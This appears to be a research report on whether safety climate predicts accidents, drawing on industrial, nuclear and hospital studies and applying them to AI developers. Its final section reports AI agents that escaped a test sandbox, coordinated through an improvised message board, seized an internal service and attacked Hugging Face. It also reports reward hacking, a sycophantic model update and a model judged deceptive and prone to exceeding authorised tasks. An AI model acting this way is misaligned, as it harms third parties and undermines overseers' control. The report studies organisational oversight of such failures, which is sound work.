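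All these figures include a correction for imprecise measurement, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw correlations. They are also averages over very different workplaces. Beus's team estimated that the true correlation between group climate and later injuries could range from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces climate may not predict injuries at all.

### Do accidents change the climate?

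Beus's team call the gap between −0.29 and −0.24 "very small", and with so few samples, chance could easily have produced it. The clear link with past injuries is more important. When a colleague breaks an arm at work, people reconsider how seriously their employer takes safety, so a study that surveys staff and then looks up last year's injuries can't show that a good climate prevents injuries.

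Counting injuries after the survey gives better evidence that safety climate affects accidents, but doesn't prove it. For example, an old factory with leaking pipes that had accidents last year will probably have more next year, and its staff rate its safety climate poorly because they can see the leaks. Their ratings would correctly predict next year's accidents even if safety climate had no effect on accidents.

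This could account for much of the published link. Suppose climate has no effect on injuries, staff judge the climate only by last year's injuries, and factories' injury rates correlate at 0.6 from one year to the next (an invented figure). Climate would still correlate with next year's injuries at about −0.17 (−0.29 × 0.6), which is most of the −0.24 that Beus's team found.

One result suggests that climate has some effect. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22), as you would expect if commitment prevents injuries. It was also the only aspect of climate whose link with later injuries was consistent across different settings. However, Morrow's team describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which a better climate led to safer behaviour, and safer behaviour to fewer accidents the next year,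 but climate itself did not predict the next year's accidents. Neal and Griffin argue that climate affects accidents indirectly, through behaviour. That is plausible, but the study could have produced the same results if climate had only a very small effect.

Unreported injuries also create a bias in the other direction. Beus's team cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research by Probst and colleagues that linked poor climates to more under-reporting. If a company with a good climate has 10 accidents and records nine, while a company with a poor climate has 20 and records eight, the second company appears safer in the records. If this pattern is common, the real link between climate and accidents is stronger than the published one.

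Newer work has not resolved the question. The same paper on job stress cites a systematic review by Kalteh and colleagues, which concluded that improving the climate can reduce accidents. *Enhancing hospital safety* reports a strong link between climate and how safely hospital staff work, but calls for further research to establish that climate is a cause. Deliberately changing the climate would test this directly, and some hospitals have tried to change it.

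A safety climate survey can be useful to a regulator even if climate has no effect on accidents, because low scores may be a sign of physical hazards such as leaking pipes. But a company that raised its scores without fixing the pipes would be no safer, and the regulator could no longer rely on the scores to detect the hazard.

### Texas City and the limits of injury rates

Most of these studies measure ordinary workplace injuries, which can be a poor guide to the risk of disasters. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The refinery had a low injury rate. An independent panel chaired by James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its American refineries had the risk of such accidents under control.

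Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained. Gloves, handrails and care on ladders reduce injuries, but they don't stop operators from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City. Preventing that takes working gauges and alarms, prompt repairs and enough staff. A refinery can improve its record on falls and cuts for years while its equipment deteriorates.

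Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied process safety at a large multinational manufacturer. They compared survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites with spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. Two of their 12 questions came from the Baker panel's survey of BP's refineries.

Sites where staff reported good routine housekeeping had fewer small fires, with a correlation of −0.40 for the year before and −0.44 for the year after. Prompt correction of safety problems showed a similar pattern. The links with earlier and later incidents were about equally strong, as in the meta-analysis by Beus's team. (Several of the same researchers worked on both.)

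Payne's team calculated 288 correlations, and 15 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 5% of the time. Across 288 correlations, however, chance could have produced about 14 such results. In the study's favour, all 15 are in the expected direction and 14 of them come from just two questions. Answers about housekeeping may also reflect the site's physical condition more than its safety climate, since a plant with oil on the floor probably has leaks.

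One question borrowed from the BP survey was whether operators could act at once when a safety device failed, including by shutting equipment down. The answers were almost unrelated to incidents of any type. Payne's team suggest that so many sites in this well-run company gave operators this power that there was little difference between sites to analyse. That doesn't fit their own figures very well, because sites differed more on this question than on housekeeping. A better explanation is that the power to stop work matters most in the worst emergencies, which were so rare at the company that the researchers had to leave them out. Either way, the study doesn't support the idea that authority to stop work prevents accidents.

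The nuclear study is the better test. Plants with higher survey scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 the year after. Of the 11 performance measures, six were significantly linked to the overall score in the first year and seven in the second. Some of these measures are not really independent of culture, since they count problems that inspectors had attributed to things like poor decision-making. Shutdowns are a more independent measure, although an emergency shutdown is a sign that something went wrong, not an accident.

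Only the injury rate had no significant link to the overall score in either year, and Morrow and colleagues suggest that it is less relevant to a nuclear plant's safety culture than the other measures. The evidence for this is thin, although it would fit Texas City. The correlation with injuries was about zero in the first year and −0.25 in the second, which just missed significance and was almost as strong as the link with shutdowns. The researchers also warn that because their study used a single survey, it cannot show that culture caused any of these differences.

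### Which kind of accident AI resembles

The severe harms feared from AI are more like refinery explosions than falls from ladders. They are rare and depend on permissions, monitoring and how systems connect. As Manheim pointed out, they would also mostly hurt people other than the developers.

Companies can count AI's everyday failures, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, much as factories count injuries. But a company might wrongly treat a falling count as proof of safety in general, as BP did. It could halve its chatbot's error rate in the same year that it gave its agents access to systems nobody monitors. Counting wrong answers would be a poor way to predict unsanctioned actions by AI models. According to Fortune (2026), models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI have taken such actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

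The chemical and nuclear studies are therefore more relevant to AI than the meta-analyses, although each covered only about 60 sites and measured warning signs rather than disasters. AI developers could collect warning signs more easily than power plants can, because software can log every action that a safeguard blocks.

### Surveys of AI developers

As of December 2026, searches have found no validated safety climate survey of AI developers. To validate one, researchers would have to show that its questions measure something coherent, that colleagues give broadly similar answers, that scores differ between companies or teams, and that the scores predict something measured independently, such as incidents. Frontier developers may well run the anonymous staff surveys that the EU Code of Practice suggests, but they don't have to publish the results.

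The nearest attempt is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle concerns. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University and has promised a report. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. These choices should make people more willing to answer, but they also prevent anyone from matching the answers to each company's safety record.

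*Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) presents a 108-item questionnaire for "AI-native" organisations, including questions on whether leaders enforce ethical limits when doing so requires sacrifices. The questionnaire measures leadership, which is only one influence on how staff see safety. Of the safety frameworks that outside reviewers scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only xAI's mentions employee surveys, and its example is asking staff to predict AI progress. The reviewers counted this in favour of xAI's risk culture, which seems generous.

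Some evidence suggests that people who work with AI find it hard to speak up. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with engineers, who described workplaces where raising concerns harms people's careers. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, while 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Interviews can't show how common a problem is, and companies that use AI may differ from those that build it. But the gap between executives' and employees' answers is a reason not to rely on questionnaires that companies fill in themselves, such as the Future of Life Institute's (2025) questionnaire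 on whistleblowing policies.

Open letters can't replace safety climate surveys either. Fortune mentions one from July 2026 signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers. Because employees chose whether to sign, the letter shows that many are worried, but not how their colleagues feel or which company treats safety best.

Without a common survey, nobody can say whether the frontier developers differ in safety climate or whether any differences matter. Surveying the six companies on AIWI's list would not be enough to show whether they matter, because with only six data points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant, and the correlations found in other industries are much weaker. Researchers would need to compare teams within companies, survey them more than once and obtain each team's incident records.

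## Trials of organisational change in hospitals and clinics

Hospitals have changed how their staff work and then counted infections, complications and deaths. These studies come closer to causal evidence than surveys of safety climate do, although many lack a comparison group and few are randomised.

Some hospitals have adopted the high-reliability principles as a package. In one such programme, the rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. That result is hard to trust, because an event counted only if someone reported it and reviewers decided that care had fallen below the accepted standard. Narrower changes provide a better test when the outcome measured is less open to dispute, such as deaths after surgery.

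### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour. Others get the team talking. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns.

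Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate nearly halved, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then studied 101 hospitals and found almost no change in the death rate.

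| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| How the checklist arrived | Local leader, support from management, feedback on each hospital's weak points | Province-wide, around the time compliance became public |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
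| Source of data on complications | Trained data collectors | Administrative records |

Neither study had a comparison group, so any other improvement at Haynes's hospitals during those months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The deaths were also few, roughly 56 before and 32 after. Ontario's numbers are far larger, but a modest benefit is still possible there. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a halving is very unlikely, at least in Ontario.

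The two studies' findings on deaths in rich countries are closer than their headline results. At Haynes's four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but as in Ontario, the change was not statistically significant. The findings on complications are harder to reconcile, because complications fell by almost a third at those four hospitals and barely changed in Ontario. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since administrative records probably miss complications that a trained observer would catch.

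The usual explanation is that many Ontario teams treated the checklist as a formality. In July 2010 the province began requiring hospitals to report their compliance publicly, which essentially made the checklist mandatory, according to Healthy Debate (2015). Nearly all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

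This explanation is plausible, but some evidence doesn't fit it. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran an educational programme or something similar when they introduced the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, presumably because they were keener, did no better than those that adopted it late. Urbach and colleagues noted that only studies that added team training or a broader safety system had matched Haynes's results, but even those additions don't reliably work. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study that added team training, monitoring and coaching. In that study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%.

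Studies with better comparisons favour the checklist. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial, introducing it to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Because some specialties had the checklist before others, the researchers could separate its effect from general improvement. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 37% with a national safety programme that included the checklist, while non-surgical patients saw no such improvement, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. This is weaker evidence for the checklist, which was only one part of the programme.

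The surgical checklist probably prevents complications where teams actually use it, but the halving of deaths first reported looks too large. In a BMJ debate, Haynes and Gawande defended the checklist as a tool that helps surgical teams perform better. Their opponents argued that health workers, who are tired of safety initiatives, would find more modest claims about its benefits more credible.

### Infections in intensive care

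Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein, which can let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on a programme in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff were asked to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, avoid placing catheters in the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

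None of these steps was new, but the programme also made organisational changes. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, staff regularly saw their unit's infection rates, and a nurse could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The programme had no comparison group.

England copied Michigan's programme to reduce bloodstream infections between 2009 and 2011, under the name "Matching Michigan". Infections in adult critical care units fell by 60%, although *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied a lot in how they detected, diagnosed and reported them. These differences can affect the counts, because a unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections.

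The English units joined in four waves, so the programme's evaluators, Bion and colleagues (2013), could check whether infections fell faster once a unit's staff had been trained, and they found that they did not. Figures from only before and after the programme would have made it look like a second success. Infections that patients already had when they reached intensive care were also falling, which the programme could hardly have caused. The evaluators concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, since English hospitals were already working hard on infection control.

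Even so, a randomised trial suggests that Michigan's infections would not have fallen without its programme. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) assigned 45 American intensive care units to start a similar programme immediately or several months later. Infections fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started first and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those still waiting. The first group began with a higher rate, so it had more room to improve, but the waiting units also improved sharply once they started.

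The results most likely differ because the programme helps most where staff are not yet following the five steps. By 2009, many English units may have had little left to gain from it. Such programmes also take considerable effort. For PROHIBIT, another randomised study, one Italian hospital ran 12 four-hour courses for 260 staff and appointed five "champions" within the unit (Raglio, van der Kooi and colleagues, 2013, *Implementing an extensive central venous catheter bundle*).

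### Team training in veterans' hospitals

The American health service for military veterans trained its surgical staff to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, and to challenge each other when something looked unsafe. The methods came from aviation. Each hospital had two months of preparation, a day of training and a year of quarterly coaching calls.

The service could not train every hospital at once, so Neily and colleagues (2010) could compare 74 trained hospitals with 34 still waiting. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. Deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, as you would expect if the training worked.

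The main weakness is that the hospitals were not trained in random order. The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the waiting hospitals with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever they do, so some of the extra improvement may not be due to training. The service was going to stagger the training anyway, so it could have largely solved this problem with little extra effort by drawing lots for the order.

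### One AI tool with and without coaching

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult software sends their notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which checks them for mistakes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then ignore it. An earlier version worked only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in about 60% of visits.

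Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool had some initial training but no organised follow-up. At the start, 35–40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as for colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good.

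In March, Penda changed how it managed the tool. Branch managers and a respected colleague at each clinic explained why the tool mattered and coached clinicians individually. Clinicians learned how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, and Penda's leaders publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

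Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, compared with those without it.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

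These results are a real counterpart to the invented example of two companies with identical monitors. When the study began, about 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert at the first check, and 35–40% still had one at the end of the visit, so clinicians resolved perhaps one in six. By the end of the study, 35% of visits started with a red alert and 20% finished with one, so clinicians resolved a little over two in five. These fractions are rough because a visit that starts green can turn red later. The improvement is large, but even after weeks of coaching and comparison with their peers, clinicians probably left more than half of these alerts unresolved.

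Factors other than management could explain some of this improvement. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and made the software much faster, after finding that responses were reaching clinicians too late. Red alerts did not always appear early on, and clinicians had more practice by March. The study randomised access to the tool but not the coaching. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap, so the larger reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be partly due to chance.

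During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after several red alerts from the tool went unheeded. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the baby's breathing again, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Another patient, a young adult with chest pain, died after seeing a clinician for whom the tool was running silently. It had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

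### Better notes or healthier patients?

The physicians who rated Penda's visits saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and their notes got longer, so some of the errors it appeared to prevent may have been omissions from the notes rather than mistakes in care.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after seeing feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

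Penda's patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not. This difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time there were no extra incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool,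 but the difference was not statistically significant.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from this trial and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

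Both studies found better notes, and neither found a significant difference in patients' health, so together they are weak evidence that the tool works only with coaching. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures and could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some of its control group may already have learned from using the tool. Testing the coaching itself would require giving everyone the tool and randomising who gets coached.

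Following more alerts does not always make care safer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda was using the earlier version. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of those suggestions ended up in the final notes. It also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own notes in 118 visits. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that follow-up found the bad advice had not harmed any patients. Even so, a manager who rewards staff for following every alert would sometimes reward them for accepting harmful advice.

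Penda had audited 100 cases itself when it introduced that version, and found no unsafe advice. At the outside panel's rate, it should have found unsafe advice in about eight. The model's instructions may have changed in between, but more likely the two groups of reviewers applied different standards. AI companies that audit their own safeguards could have the same problem.

### What the successes had in common

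The programmes with the best results tended to have someone local in charge and to show staff their own figures. Haynes's team required a leader at each hospital and support from its management, and told each hospital where it was falling short before introducing the checklist. Michigan's units had their own leaders and were shown their own infection rates. Penda's clinicians ignored most alerts until someone measured how often they did so and talked to them about it. Ontario also measured compliance, but relied on hospitals' own reports that they had completed the checklist, which are easier to fake than an infection rate.

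Real authority is the hardest of these factors to assess. Michigan's nurses could stop a procedure, which may have mattered a great deal, but they had this power alongside everything else in the programme. The same is true of local leadership and feedback. No study here varied these factors one at a time, and it is easy to credit a success to whichever features sound wise in hindsight.

Results are also harder to interpret when hospitals volunteer. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) describes a twelve-part checklist programme in South Carolina that any hospital could join if it formed a team of clinical and executive leaders. Deaths after surgery later fell in the hospitals that completed the programme and rose slightly in the rest of the state. Local ownership may explain the difference, or the hospitals able to finish the programme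 may already have been better run.

Of this evidence, the findings on how staff respond to alerts transfer best to AI companies. Penda's experience suggests that a company monitoring its AI agents should measure how often staff act on alerts, find out why they sometimes don't, and fix slow or badly tuned alerts before blaming staff attitudes.

Much less of the evidence from these hospital trials applies to training a new model. Doctors already knew that clean skin and timely antibiotics prevent infections, so the programmes only had to get people to do what worked. A nurse who stopped a doctor could point to the skipped step. Nobody has an equally well-tested list of steps for making a new frontier model safe, and an engineer who wants to stop a training run may have only an odd test result to point to.

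Hospitals also get far more feedback than AI companies. Even so, Ontario's researchers had data on more than 215,000 patients and could not tell whether the checklist reduced deaths by a fifth or did nothing. Penda's trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. Severe AI accidents are too rare for this kind of comparison, so a company would have to judge an organisational change using more frequent events, for example by measuring how quickly staff deal with serious alerts.

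## Incidents and employees' accounts at frontier AI developers

How quickly staff deal with serious alerts became a pressing question at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already come across related behaviour three times.

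### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives an unusually detailed record of who noticed what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and agents going online when they were not allowed to | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
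| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service, and responders found that they had also taken control of it | Took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
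| 19–21 July | A new alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day |

The first sighting came about six weeks before the breach. The people who responded on 27 June also knew that agents were leaving each other messages. Yet OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests. Agents were exchanging messages again within about a day.

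OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July shows how little of this information had spread within the company. Several people there had seen agents going where they should not, but whoever wrote to Hugging Face treated OpenAI as a possible victim. OpenAI discovered its own role only after agents set off an alert by breaking into its internal systems, in a separate incident from the attack. Hugging Face would probably have discovered OpenAI's role anyway, since its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

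The decision of 27 June looks bad now, but the on-call staff may have had good reason for it. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so a security tool that watches them may raise many false alarms. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff were getting or how many had proved harmless. Without those numbers, it is hard to say whether the staff were careless or made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong.

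OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals the company missed "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". In the summary, then, OpenAI concedes a failure, not just that the information existed. The summary also lists weak escalation among the causes of the incident.

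OpenAI then centralised its response to such incidents. Its new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, somebody has to find a good enough reason to continue a test. On 27 June, the test apparently carried on unless somebody found a good enough reason to stop it, and the engineers on the night before *Challenger*'s launch likewise had to justify a delay. It is unclear whether the June alert would have counted as severe. If false alarms are common, the rule will also stop many tests needlessly, and staff would then be tempted to declare alerts false quickly.

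### Weak isolation or normalised deviance?

One technical explanation of the breach is that the isolation was too weak, and that any company using the same software would have had the same trouble. Good evidence supports this. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The response of 5 July was prompt and competent by ordinary security standards, and it held for about a day. Part of the fault also lay in the models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions.

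The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI's customers get. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Leaving out some of these protections was sensible, because the tests were meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, because watching an agent does not make it less capable. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. It was using this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but did not run it on these tests. The gap was therefore a choice about priorities or an oversight, not a limit of the technology.

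OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a real improvement, but a different tool had alerted staff in June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. An extra alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the people who received it had reacted differently. In the invented example with two companies, OpenAI's estimate corresponds to the share of events that the monitor flags, and the June decision to the share of flags that staff act on.

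The other explanation is the normalisation of deviance. If that happened here, staff would have seen the agents' misconduct and carried on because they recognised it as something they had seen before. The June decision could fit this explanation. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by unintended means, "a common problem", and people who see small cheats every week may well treat a big one as more of the same.

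But much of the record doesn't fit. NASA had years of flights to get used to eroded O-rings, while OpenAI's staff had six weeks. On 5 July they did not treat the agents' behaviour as ordinary, since they took the service offline the same day. The leaders in charge that day could not have grown used to a message board they had not heard about. Their problem was that information got lost between departments, which Barkett and colleagues list as a separate mechanism of drift.

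A gap in organisational design explains more of the sequence than either reading does. To security staff, agents taking over a server looked like an intrusion, so they closed the hole. The question of why the agents were cooperating belonged to researchers who study model behaviour, and nobody had the job of bringing the two groups together. OpenAI says much the same when it writes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of incident. (A company has some reason to prefer this diagnosis, because a missing procedure is less embarrassing than a bad culture and much easier to fix.)

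The events of July suggest that the on-call staff could not have prevented everything by stopping the test on 27 June. OpenAI interrupted the tests after the outage, but the breach still happened because agents in the new runs found another way out. Stopping in June would have helped only if someone had used the time to ask why the agents were talking to each other. On this view, the restart on 7 July was the more important decision, and OpenAI has published very little about it.

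Internal messages could settle which explanation is right. If the on-call staff wrote in June that agents do this all the time, that would support normalisation of deviance as the explanation. If they wrote that the isolation would hold, they trusted the technology too much, and if they wrote that stopping was not their decision, the problem was unclear authority. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so these messages may eventually become public, as Boeing's did.

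### One release that went ahead and one that did not

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. Users soon found that it flattered them and praised their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a review published on 2 May, the company wrote that its standard tests had looked good and trial users had seemed to like the new version, but that launching it had been the wrong decision.

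OpenAI's testers had an impression that something was wrong, but the numbers favoured launching. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the numbers could not have backed up the testers' concerns. The testers had not clearly identified the problem either, since their worries were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI promised that in future it would block a launch based on such impressions, even when the numbers looked good.

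In September 2026, pre-release testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

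This cancellation is the best public evidence that safety tests can stop a major launch at OpenAI. Dropping a flagship product a few weeks before release is expensive, and a company that treated its tests as a formality would not have done it. The decision does not establish that the culture had improved since GPT-4o, because two other things had changed. The Astra model failed tests, so the people who objected could cite test results, which GPT-4o's testers could not. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face incident, while state attorneys general were asking questions. A better test of the culture would be a launch that staff are uneasy about even though the model has good test results and the company is under no outside scrutiny.

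### What insiders have described

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. It had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it.

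Leike's claim about computing power is more useful than his claim about culture, because someone with access to the records could check it. It also concerns the kind of resource that boards should now oversee under the EU's Code. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gives sceptics some reason to discount his general verdict but little reason to doubt his claim about how much computing power a team received.

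Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over decisions about what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

David Robinson's account, from October 2026, is the most relevant to safety culture. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety team's work on transparency. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned and blamed the company's culture rather than the rules he had helped write, telling NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026,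 *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He calls his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, 2026), much as Vaughan described the managers at NASA.

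OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. These measures are mostly technical, so the reply does not really address a complaint about culture. The company could fairly have pointed to Astra, which it had shelved that same week.

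Robinson is right that trial and error guarantees some failures, but that doesn't settle whether a company should stop using it. Developers learn things from releases that they cannot learn in advance, and when a GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI withdrew it within days. The method becomes indefensible when a single failure could do severe and lasting damage, so the disagreement is about how close today's models are to that point. The Hugging Face incident, which Robinson cites, doesn't clearly support his complaint about sprinting "from one launch to the next". It happened in an internal test, and slower launches would not have prevented it unless launch pressure was the reason for restarting the tests after two days, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

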